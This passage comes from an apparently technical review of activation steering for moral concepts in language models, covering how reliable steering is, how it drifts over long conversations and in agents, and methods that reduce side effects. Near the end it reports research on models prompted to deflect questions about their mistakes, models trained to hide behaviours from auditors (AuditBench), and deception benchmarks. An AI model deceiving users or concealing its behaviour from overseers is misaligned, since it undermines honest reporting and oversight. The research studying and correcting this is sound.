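Even high agreement shows only that the examples have something in common, which may not be the moral idea. Xu and Sun's vectors for ethical theories mostly captured a general request to apply a theory, and a request present in every example would also produce high agreement.

Braun's measures compare whole datasets. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict the outcome of steering for a single prompt and steering strength. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts that ranged from emoji use to the persona of a caring peer. GPT-5-nano sorted the answers by whether steering was too weak to show the concept, succeeded, or was so strong that the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently.

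Only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures understate how often a well-chosen steering strength works, because many of the strengths tested were bound to be too low or too high. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

To predict early whether steering would succeed, be too weak or be too strong, Fan and colleagues had the steered model generate six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and trained a classifier on the differences in activations. For vectors built from average differences, the classifier's F1 score was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 new ones. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The first two tokens provided over 75% of the information the classifier used. It correctly identified at least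 87% of the cases where steering was too strong, but wrongly classified 20 to 37% of the successes as too weak.

The classifier also shortens the search for a good strength. When Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths per prompt in the order the classifier recommended, they succeeded on about 98% as many prompts as with a full search and generated about 11% as much text.

Nobody appears to have tried this on moral vectors, and success would be harder to define. GPT-5-nano checked whether a concept was present in a coherent answer. An answer can sound caring and still recommend the wrong action, so a test of moral vectors would need to judge the recommended action as well as the tone.

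### Reading a direction and steering with it

La Cava and Tagarelli found that the best layer for steering differed from the easiest layer to read in seven of their eight models. They measured readability with the AUC, the chance that a random prompt with a good history lies further along the vector than a random prompt with a neutral one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Their results are a reason for caution about training a classifier to recognise a moral concept in a model's activations and steering at the layer where it works best.

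The gap was largest in Gemma 2 2B, where the AUC was 0.83 at the steering layer and 0.91 at the easiest layer to read. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.002, far too small to mean anything, so some of the seven mismatches may be due to chance. Reading and steering are still somewhat related. Gemma 2 9B had the highest AUC, 0.94, and some of the largest steering effects, while OLMo 2 1B had the lowest AUC, 0.59, and very small effects.

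The clearest demonstration that accurate classification does not guarantee successful steering involves facts rather than morals. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 2B that was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

The explanation is that the model, like the simplified one studied by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, uses a matrix W to turn its final activation into scores for the possible next tokens, so adding a vector d changes the scores by roughly Wd. If Wd does not raise the score of the intended word, the vector won't make that word more likely, however well d separates two groups of prompts. A classifier can use any difference between the groups, including differences that have almost no influence on the output.

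Billa turned this into a test that needs no training. It applies W to the activations at each layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, the highest count at any layer correlated with the strongest steering effect (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). In one demonstration, adding a vector towards "Paris" at layer 22 made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in the heart of Paris, but adding it at layer 13, halfway through the model, had no effect.

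This test probably does not carry over directly to moral vectors. Billa's tasks had one-word answers, and in Gemma 2 2B the correct words began to rank first only in the last third of the layers. But in five of eight cases, La Cava and Tagarelli's best steering layer was in the first half of the model. A vector added there can influence what later layers compute about the situation, and the approximation Wd leaves out that effect. The test could therefore reject a layer where moral steering works. The safest way to choose a layer is still to steer at several and measure the behaviour.

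### English and Chinese

The gap between reading a concept from a model's activations and steering with it also limits what the cross-language evidence can show. Hu and colleagues trained separate classifiers in English and Chinese to recognise the virtue and vice of each moral foundation in Llama 3.1's activations, then tested each classifier on the other language. If a classifier still works, the model presumably represents the concept similarly in both languages.

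How well the classifiers transferred between English and Chinese varied by moral foundation. Those for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well in both directions, while those for cheating, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly in both. Other concepts transferred better in one direction. For care, accuracy was about 28 percentage points higher from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. For the virtue of sanctity, it was about 30 points higher from English to Chinese.

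Hu and colleagues attribute these asymmetries to culture. The Chinese idea of care, for example, may include the Confucian virtue of *ren*, a broader benevolence that contains the English idea. A simpler explanation may be that the two accuracies come from different test sentences. If the English care sentences were easier to classify, transfer into English would look better even if the two ideas were equally broad. The sentences also came from separate English and Chinese word lists, without large-scale human checks.

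These classifiers show that some moral information is common to both languages, most clearly for degradation, but not that an English care vector would make a model's Chinese answers more caring. Hu and colleagues did not test this in their steering experiments either, because they built their vectors from sentences in both languages. To test it directly, researchers could build a vector from English sentences alone, use it to steer answers to Chinese dilemmas, and compare its effect with that of a vector built from Chinese sentences.

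### Unnoticed issues and several duties at once

In most of these tests, the moral issue is explicit in the prompt. The Moral Stories prompts include the norm, and La Cava and Tagarelli tell the model in their own prompts that a credit is plainly an error and that the character decides how much to return. The model only has to choose what to do, whereas in ordinary use it often has to notice the issue first. For example, a manager might ask for a staff rota that happens to give one person every night shift, without mentioning fairness.

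Che and Wu come closer to this situation because their requests don't name the values involved. In one, a user asks for a five-star review of a cousin's café and mentions not having been there yet. But the researchers knew which two values were in conflict and picked the steering direction to match. An operator who steers every request with a single fairness vector can't do that. To test that case, researchers would need requests with a hidden moral issue and similar requests without one. Otherwise, a vector that made the model bring up fairness everywhere would look like a success.

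None of the studies tested steering where more than two duties conflict. For example, a patient might ask a nurse to hide an infectious disease from a partner, who then asks the nurse about it directly. The nurse has to weigh privacy, honesty and the partner's safety, and how much each counts depends on the disease and the risk. A fixed care vector adds the same push regardless of these details. Hu and colleagues' adaptive method varies the push according to how likely each vice is to be present, not how much each duty should count.

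## Does the effect last in long conversations and tool-using agents?

If the operator keeps applying a steering vector, its concept usually stays present through a long conversation, but the text often breaks down into repetition. When the model is instead given an instruction once, its answers stay fluent but the requested concept or value fades. In tool-using agents, the steering strength needed for a given effect can be higher or lower than in chat, depending on the model. The most detailed evidence on agents comes from steering towards refusal, because the main moral-steering studies measured only single ratings, decisions or answers.

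### What changes after the first turn

Most of the tests described so far use one prompt and one answer. In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them, so if a model steered towards care has just advised a user to visit a sick friend, its next reply may be caring even without the vector.

To save time, a model stores some of its computations for earlier tokens and reuses them for later ones. If the operator steered those earlier tokens, the stored values contain the vector's influence, so each new token is affected by both those values and the vector itself. Clearing the stored values would not help an operator who steers every token at a constant strength, because the model would compute the same values again.

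The number of steered tokens matters more as the conversation grows. By the tenth turn, La Cava and Tagarelli's method could steer several thousand prompt tokens, while Yu and colleagues' would still steer one. Two methods with the same relative strength could therefore have increasingly different effects over a conversation, although neither study tested this.

The user may also push back. Suppose a model is undecided between a caring and an uncaring piece of advice, so that the caring one has log odds of 0. A vector adds 1 to the log odds, and each objection from the user subtracts 0.5. The probability of the caring advice is then:

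| | Before any objection | After two objections |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 27% |
| Steered | 73% | 50% |

The vector still adds 23 points, even though the steered model's drop from 73% to 50% could be mistaken for the steering wearing off. To tell whether the vector is weakening or the user is persuading the model, researchers need to compare this conversation to an unsteered conversation with the same user.

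Small faults can also make further faults more likely. A model that has written the same sentence twice is more likely to write it a third time, because repetition is a pattern to continue. In a conversation, the repeated sentence stays in the prompt for every later turn, whereas in a single-answer test it can affect only that answer.

### When the user wants the opposite value

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested values under this kind of pressure with ten scenarios, each of which sets two values from Schwartz's theory against each other. In five, the user weighs self-direction against security, for example when deciding whether to leave a stable job for freer but less certain work. The other five set universalism against power, for example when an official can approve a profitable development despite local residents' worries. The researchers treated both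 values in each pair as legitimate.

Liscio and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as assistants. Another language model played the user for ten turns and pushed for one value or the other. The researchers steered the assistants with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, or with a fixed vector built from texts that express the two values. They also tried an adaptive version of each method.

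They trained a linear classifier to measure values from the model's activations. After each reply, they ran the conversation through the model again without the steering vector, so that the vector could not raise the score directly. The outcome measure was the score for one value minus the score for its rival, in standard deviations. Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism.

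The largest change over a conversation came from a system prompt, not a steering vector. When the prompt instructed Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, the model scored 2.10 in its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 in every later one. Under the same conditions, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-3.1-8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

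Much of Qwen's fall would probably have happened without the system prompt. Its score fell by 1.96 over the ten turns with the prompt and by 1.35 with the fixed vector. But it fell by 1.18 when the user pushed for security and the assistant had no instruction, and by 0.87 when neither had one. Qwen's first reply expressed self-direction strongly in all these unsteered conversations, and its later replies were milder. Llama-3.1-70B gives better evidence that a prompt's effect fades, because its score fell by 0.73 with the prompt and hardly changed when only the user had an instruction.

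When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value that the model already favoured had the higher average score in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which of them pushed for it. This count may understate the effect of steering, because a model that strongly favours one value can move a long way towards the other and still favour the first.

Holding a model to a value it does not favour is harder. The next table covers conversations in which both the assistant and the user pushed for such a value. It shows how much the score changed from the first reply to the tenth, and a positive number means the model drifted back towards its usual preference. The last column is the average rating another model gave the steered text. Without steering, the average was about 84 for Qwen and 93 for the Llama models.

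| Model and intended value | User alone | With system prompt | With fixed vector | Coherence with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | +0.18 | +1.15 | −0.13 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, power | −0.24 | +0.94 | −0.44 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, power | +0.39 | +0.41 | −0.98 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, security | +0.09 | +1.25 | −0.48 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security | +0.03 | +0.89 | −0.14 | 79.3 |
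| Qwen3-14B, security | −1.18 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 25.0 |

Responses never drifted back with the vector, but they did with the system prompt in five of the six cases. With the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had returned to the universalist side by the seventh turn, even though the prompt and the user's messages both contained arguments for power.

However, broken text can also produce a steady score. A model that keeps repeating itself gives the classifier nearly the same text at every turn, so the score barely moves. Liscio and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's scores fluctuated least in the settings where its text had collapsed, and they do not count this as stability. The two Llama rows for power are the best evidence that a vector's effect lasts, because the text remained readable. But the score was about as steady when the user pushed for power and no vector was applied.

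### Collapse in one direction

How coherent the text remained depended on the direction of steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards self-direction left coherence at about 90, but steering towards security cut it to 28. Steering towards universalism cut it to about 24, compared with 85 to 88 for power. Qwen showed the reverse for universalism and power, and wrote worse when steered towards power. Universalism is the closest of the four values to care and fairness, so the Llama result suggests that steering along moral directions may also reduce coherence.

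With an average of 28 over ten turns, at most about three replies could have reached the unsteered level of 93, so most of the replies must have been damaged. The damage was mainly repetition. When the vector pushed Qwen towards security, up to 74% of the sentences in a reply closely matched one from an earlier turn, compared with 9% without steering.

Weaker steering avoided the collapse in the Llama models but had little effect on their values. Steered towards security with the user's support, Llama-3.1-8B had a coherence of 90 at an alpha of 3, 28 at 4 and 12 at 5. Its average value score barely changed between 4 and 5. Qwen's text was already worse at an alpha of 2, the lowest strength tested. The adaptive vector, which steered less when the activation already pointed in the intended direction, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

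These results depend on a classifier that Liscio and colleagues trained on separate short texts and did not check against human readings of the conversations. When ranking texts by how strongly they expressed a value, the classifier did worse on power than on the other three values. A language model played the user and began with a fixed opening line, so a real person might be more persuasive or give up sooner.

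### Ordinary concepts over many turns

The contrast between vectors and prompts is easier to see when nobody pushes back. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered it towards five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods: islands, textures, mathematics, the regulation of medicines, and negative criticism of art. Every conversation used the same follow-up questions, which took their subject from the earlier answers.

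A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
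| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Steering with the standard vector, a difference of averages like most of the moral vectors, preserved the concept throughout, but fluency collapsed, which Xenos and colleagues attribute to repetition loops. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fully fluent, but a fifth of them lost the concept. An operator would have needed to monitor both fluency and the presence of the concept to detect both failures.

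A third of the replies with the standard vector were already not fluent at the start. Xenos and colleagues chose each steering method's settings by its performance on the first turn, and they added the vector to every token as a fraction of that token's own activation. In their main experiments, the smallest step on this scale was a relative strength of 0.10. The effect might have lasted longer at a lower strength, so the fall from 36% to 10% describes a vector tuned for single answers, not the best that a standard vector can do in a long conversation.

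The paper proposes a filtered vector. It starts from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average across all concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where the target concept varies more than the others do. This removes some of the unrelated content, such as topic or writing style, that an ordinary average includes. The filtered vector is still one fixed vector added at every token, so steering this way does not inevitably lead to collapse within 20 turns, but its fluency also fell, from 98% to 83%.

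The test covered only 30 conversations per method, and no user objected to the concept. Steady expression is also a doubtful goal for a moral concept, because a model that mentions compassion in all 20 replies, even one about a train timetable, is preaching.

### An instruction given once

*DIAL* (2026) compares a trained adapter with prompting. The adapter is a small network that uses the text of an instruction to compute a new change to the activation at every token. It makes no change if the activation already lies far enough in the intended direction, so its results do not apply directly to a fixed vector. The test joined ten separate requests into one conversation with a model trained only on single-turn examples. Two language models scored the presence of the concept from 0 to 2.

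With the concept specified only once, the scores were:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, active at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt, in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

By the tenth turn, the prompted model was close to the unsteered score of 0.16. The adapter's effect lasted longer but also weakened, even though the adapter acted on every token. From the second turn onwards, it scored 0.65 lower on average than when it received the same requests in separate conversations. Applying an intervention continuously therefore doesn't guarantee a constant effect, because the growing context counteracts it.

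The prompt's effect faded much faster in the DIAL test than in the test by Xenos and colleagues, where the concept still appeared in 71% of the replies after 20 turns. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. Xenos and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt and asked follow-up questions that led back to earlier answers, which already contained the concept. In the DIAL test, the instruction was in the user's first message, and each new request could take the conversation in a different direction.

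The researchers found remedies for both kinds of fading. When they repeated the prompt in every message, it still scored 1.27 at the tenth turn, and the repeated prompt together with the adapter scored 1.62. They also trained a second adapter, placing unrelated earlier turns before half of its training examples. Its overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, whereas the original adapter's score had fallen to 0.75 by the end. So the original adapter faded partly because its training included no long contexts. Researchers likewise build most steering vectors from short, separate texts.

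### From chat to a tool-using agent

An agent works in a loop. In the common ReAct format, the model writes a line of reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its prompt describes the tools and the rules for calling them, which an ordinary chat prompt does not. Operators still tend to choose a steering strength in chat and then use the same strength for agents.

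Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether this is safe by giving models about 200 requests in both settings at different steering strengths. The agent's tools were dummies that always returned the same results. In the tests described here, the vector pushed the model towards refusal. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the coherent answers in each setting and found its midpoint, the strength at which the vector has half of its full effect.

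The next table gives these half-effect strengths. The last column is an invented illustration of what would happen if an operator used the half-effect strength from chat in the agent. It assumes that the effect, as a share of its maximum, is

1 / (1 + (m / alpha)⁴),

where m is the half-effect strength in the agent. The exponent of 4 is made up, so the column shows the kind of error to expect, not measured rates.

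| Model | Half effect in chat | Half effect in agent | Agent compared with chat | Effect in agent at the chat strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 21% higher | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 1% lower | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 37% lower | 87% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 38% lower | 87% |

An operator who wanted half the full effect and used the strength that produces it in chat would steer the Llama agent too weakly and the larger Qwen and Gemma agents too strongly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strength from chat is 60% higher than the agent needs. The strengths themselves cannot be compared between models.

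The decreases in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma are statistically clear, but the tiny change in Qwen2.5-3B is not. Llama's increase is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 1.3, but in Pinto's stricter analysis, which left out the strongest doses, the interval reached just below zero. Without Llama, there would be no reliable example of an agent that needs stronger steering than a chat model.

Pinto found that the vector's maximum effect was almost the same in the agent. The highest points of the fitted curves differed by no more than about 0.01 between the two settings, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. But the strength needed to reach that maximum changed. This fits the theory of steering strength, in which the position of the curve depends on the context.

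Comparing chat and agent settings at a single steering strength can be badly misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent ranged from 0.84 to ten times the effect in chat, depending on the strength. At a strength where the agent already refuses but the chat model hardly reacts, the agent looks extremely sensitive. Once both refuse nearly everything, the difference disappears or reverses.

### Why the agent needs a different strength

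Relative strength, which accounts for the length of the activations, does not fully solve this problem. Pinto found that activations were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent than in chat in all five cases measured. The same vector is therefore relatively stronger in the agent, which might help explain why Qwen needed less of it. But this makes Llama's result harder to explain, because the Llama agent needed about 36% more steering than the chat model in relative terms, compared with 21% in absolute terms.

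Two other differences between chat and the agent also failed to explain the Llama result. Before steering, Llama's activations pointed towards refusal to different degrees in the two settings, and each unit of alpha moved them about 19% further in the agent than in chat. Given either difference, the agent should have needed weaker steering.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the change in the other models. Pinto's chat prompt included an instruction encouraging the model to comply, but the agent prompt did not. That instruction should make the model harder to steer into refusing, so the chat setting may have needed stronger steering for a reason unrelated to tools. This would fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, but again not the result for Llama.

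Pinto also could not predict how the required steering strength would change in a new model. Before testing Gemma, Pinto forecast from Gemma's activations that the agent would need stronger steering than the chat model, but it needed much weaker steering. For now, the only dependable way to find a suitable strength is to test several in the agent itself.

Such a test has to count broken answers as well as refusals. In OLMo-2-7B, the measured refusal effect in the agent reached 0.995 at a strength of 30, which suggests nearly perfect control, but only in the 23% of runs that were still coherent. At the next strength, 43, the effect was gone and about 1% of the runs were coherent.

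This collapse also made the estimate of the half-effect strength unreliable. The fitted curve put it at 37.1 in the agent, compared with 16.7 in chat, which would have been the largest increase in the study. But by a simpler method, finding where the measured effect first passed one half, the agent appeared to need less steering than the chat model. Pinto therefore excluded the case. An operator who tested only strengths of 30 and below, and looked only at coherent answers, would have had no warning of the collapse.

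### Moral vectors in agents

The main moral-steering studies do not show what a care or fairness vector does in an agent that acts over many steps. Refusal is the closest behaviour that has been measured well, but it is an easier case because a refusal can end the task at the first step. Pinto also did not record exactly how many turns each run lasted. A moral vector would have to influence a series of choices, such as which records to open, whom to contact and whether to report an error, while the agent keeps working.

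There is some evidence that steering can change an agent's actions as well as its words. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who took the average difference in activations between two tools and added it to the residual stream. The model then usually chose the other tool, and it also changed its request to the form that tool required. However, each test involved a single choice from a menu, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the agent has to deal with the consequences of its choice. Choosing between a calendar and a search engine is also simpler than choosing the fairer of two actions.

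Small effects, good or bad, add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 98% chance of acting acceptably at each one. Its chance of completing the task without a lapse is 67%. If a moral vector raises the chance at each step to 99%, the chance for the whole task rises to 82%. But if the same vector garbles 1% of the agent's tool calls, and every step needs one, 18% of tasks will contain at least one broken call.

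## Can the side effects be reduced, and when is a prompt better?

Operators can avoid much of the damage from steering by choosing its strength carefully and applying it only to the tokens that need it. These remedies protect the model's writing and knowledge, but they don't make a vector better at representing a particular moral idea. A prompt is usually better if a short instruction can describe the desired behaviour and the operator controls the prompt. A vector is more useful for producing a partial effect or counteracting a prompt that the operator doesn't trust.

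### Choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues choose the steering strength in two steps. They first rule out strengths that break the output, then search the lower strengths for the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a fixed limit.

An invented example shows how the two steps work together:

| Alpha | Answers showing the concept | Rise in loss | Answers to unrelated prompts |
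|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.02 | Different |
| 2 | 55% | 0.08 | Different |
| 3 | 70% | 0.18 | Different |
| 4 | 74% | 0.32 | Nearly identical |

The first step rules out an alpha of 4. The operator would then choose 2 with a budget of 0.10, or 3 with a budget of 0.20.

The method protects only what the budget covers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026) used a similar rule for honesty and compassion vectors. For each steering method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that scored highest on honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. The ordinary honesty vector passed this test in Llama-3.3-70B but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 13 points. An operator who wants to preserve the model's knowledge therefore has to include a knowledge test in the budget, and one who expects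 long conversations has to test those too.

The search has to be repeated for each model. The best layers were 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama, but 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. To save time, the researchers suggest testing mainly the middle layers, reusing the same range of strengths for different traits, and starting with a small set of prompts.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

An ordinary steering vector shifts every token's activations equally, including those already far enough in the intended direction. The April 2026 study compares this with two methods that leave those activations unchanged.

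The researchers gave each model a malicious system prompt, then tried to undo the prompt's effect by steering. In the honesty test, the model played an assistant that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the prompt told it to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion test, the prompt told it to be dismissive towards people in distress.

To build each vector, they collected the model's own good and bad answers in 50 situations and averaged the activations over each answer. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier supplies a direction and also a boundary, which is the position along that direction where an activation is equally likely to belong to either group. The three methods use them as follows:

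- **Fixed amount.** Add the same vector to every token. An alpha of 1 moves a token by the distance between the average bad answer and the average good one.
- **Target.** If a token lies below the boundary, move it to a chosen position among the good answers. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
- **Mirror.** If a token lies below the boundary, move it by 2 × alpha × its distance from the boundary. With alpha at 1, it lands equally far on the other side. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

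Suppose the boundary is at 0, the average bad answer is at −2 and the average good one is at 2. The target is 3, and alpha is 1 for the other two methods. Three tokens would then move like this:

| Starting position | Fixed amount | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The fixed amount pushes the third token, which was already good, far beyond the average good answer, but moves the worst token only as far as the boundary.

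A language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B at the chosen settings. The MMLU columns show the change in points from the unsteered score of 82.2.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
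| Malicious prompt, fixed amount | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Malicious prompt, target | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

All three methods restored much of the lost honesty and most of the lost compassion. The mirror method did the least harm to knowledge but also had the weakest effect, so some of its advantage may come from steering less. When the aim was honesty, the target method did more harm than the fixed-amount method. In Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method treats many of them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. The mirror method moves activations near the boundary only slightly.

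In Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, steering by a fixed amount restored honesty best, scoring 80 against 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method. It did worst on compassion, scoring 71 against 77 and 78 respectively. Both selective methods kept MMLU within about 2.5 points of normal. A selective method is therefore safer on average, but an operator still has to check where ordinary text falls relative to the boundary.

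A third test used a prompt that told the model to insult people. It allows a fairer comparison because the methods had more similar effects. In Llama, the fixed amount at an alpha of 3 restored the score for non-toxic answers to 85, the target method to 83 and the mirror method to 79. A judge also chose between steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, where a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. The fixed amount had a win rate of 6% at that strength, while the selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. The researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so the two sets of figures describe slightly different interventions. Even so, the small difference in effect can't explain such a large gap in win rates.

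### Repetition over a conversation

The study also tested whether these gains last. In the compassion test, a second copy of the model played a distressed user in 40 ten-turn conversations. All three methods kept the answers compassionate, but the answers became less coherent when the steering amount was fixed.

Repetition explains at least part of this decline. With the fixed amount, the share of four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same answer rose from about 0.04 to about 0.18 by the ninth turn. The share rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method.

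The honesty conversations were shorter, with five turns in each of 20 scenarios, and this measure stayed below 0.05 for every method. Answers still repeated phrases from earlier turns, most often with the fixed amount and least often with the mirror method. Some repetition is normal because a longer conversation contains more phrases to repeat, but the mirror method stayed close to the unsteered honest model's level.

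The selective methods might therefore prevent the collapse that other studies found with fixed vectors. But the adaptive vector of Liscio and colleagues, which also steered less when the activation already pointed in the intended direction, only delayed the collapse. So selective steering does not guarantee readable text, although the two studies differ in their models, strengths and targets.

Selective steering also has to include the prompt's tokens. The fixed amount raised Llama's honesty to 75 when the researchers steered every token, but to just 38 when they steered only the tokens it generated. Steering the malicious instructions probably weakens their influence before the answer begins.

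### Dishonesty from other sources

The researchers also tested the same honesty vector against several causes of dishonesty other than malicious prompts. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, unsteered Llama gave honest answers 53.6% of the time. The target method raised this to 81.2%, the fixed amount to 77.1% and the mirror method to 75.5%. Selective steering therefore has no clear advantage in restoring honesty, but it does less damage elsewhere.

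They also steered the two impostors in a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors try to deceive their crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute this to honesty rather than weaker play, arguing that these methods preserve ability. But the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector, so weaker play could account for part of its result, which makes the mirror method's 80% more convincing.

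Two further tests showed that a vector built from the original model can still work after fine-tuning. The first used AuditBench, which contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour from an investigator. The investigator found the behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases with the honesty vector, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. In the second test, steering reduced but did not eliminate misaligned answers from a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The rate fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method.

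These methods suit traits with a clear good and bad side. They are less suitable for adjusting, for example, how much weight a model gives to loyalty, because there is no natural boundary between too little loyalty and enough.

### Separating ethical theories

Changing the steering strength or the tokens steered cannot fix a vector that represents the wrong thing. Xu and Sun's vectors for Kantian deontology and utilitarianism had nearly the same effect, while written instructions separated the two theories almost completely. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) try to solve this problem by editing the places inside a model where the theories diverge.

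Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately through thousands of small units. The method looks for layers where both theories use some of the same heads but different units:

1. Train a simple predictor on each attention head's output, using questions about deontology and utilitarianism from the ETHICS benchmark. Keep the heads that predict the answers well for both theories.
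2. Find the feed-forward units that align with the word "deontology", and those that align with "utilitarianism".
3. To favour utilitarianism, recompute the units that belong only to deontology as if the shared heads had sent them nothing. To favour deontology, do the reverse.

This works like a switch. To get intermediate settings, Yuan and colleagues record the model's activations with the switch in each position and extract two directions, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. The user then chooses a weight for each theory, and the method makes the smallest change to the activation h that satisfies

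k × (d − u) · h = log(weight of deontology / weight of utilitarianism),

where k is a scaling constant, set to 1 in the experiments.

For example, a weight of 80% for utilitarianism requires a value of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If the activation gives 0.50, the method lowers it by 1.89. If it already gives −1.39, the method changes nothing. Adding a fixed vector would shift the value by the same amount in both cases.

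Yuan and colleagues tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The model had to judge the narrator's behaviour and give a reason beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". The outcome was the probability of naming utilitarianism rather than deontology. For comparison, they also stated the desired weights in the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B:

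| Requested weight of utilitarianism | With the prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 82.7% |
| 60% | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 36.8% | 51.1% |
| 40% | 9.6% | 40.7% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The prompt works very well for selecting one theory but poorly for mixing them, because a small change in the requested weights around 50% changes the answers a lot. Across all 11 weights tested, the average error was about 15 points with the prompt and 2 with steering. In Vicuna 7B, it was about 17 with the prompt and 5 with steering.

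The control is less dependable in other conditions. The simple switch was supposed to raise Vicuna's probability of naming utilitarianism but lowered it from 81% to 61%. In a test of Llama with utilitarianism and justice, reducing the requested weight from 50% to 40% cut the measured share of utilitarianism from 61.8% to 23.2%.

Steering mostly preserved general ability. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on school maths, factual questions and translation, and found marked losses only in Vicuna and Yi-1.5-6B when the weight of utilitarianism approached zero. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the steered answers between 4.1 and 4.9 out of 5.

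### Does the reasoning change, or only the label?

The main score measures which theory the model names, but a model could name utilitarianism and then give a reason that fits either theory. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked readers whether the reason matched the named theory in 100 answers from each of two models. The readers judged that it did in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. However, a reason that also fits the rival theory would pass this check, and the readers saw the theory's name before judging the reason.

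In a separate test that avoided the names, the model chose between never violating individual rights and maximising overall welfare. The share of welfare choices closely followed the requested weights, which suggests that the method affects more than the use of two words. But all 495 trials asked the same question, so the test doesn't measure how the model reasons about particular dilemmas.

Xu and Sun object that the direction separating the two theories recovers only about 10% of a prompt's effect when added at one layer, or up to 40% at higher strengths. Adding vectors at three layers at once had much the same effect as adding a stronger vector at one layer. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that directions for six moral systems are similarly interchangeable in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

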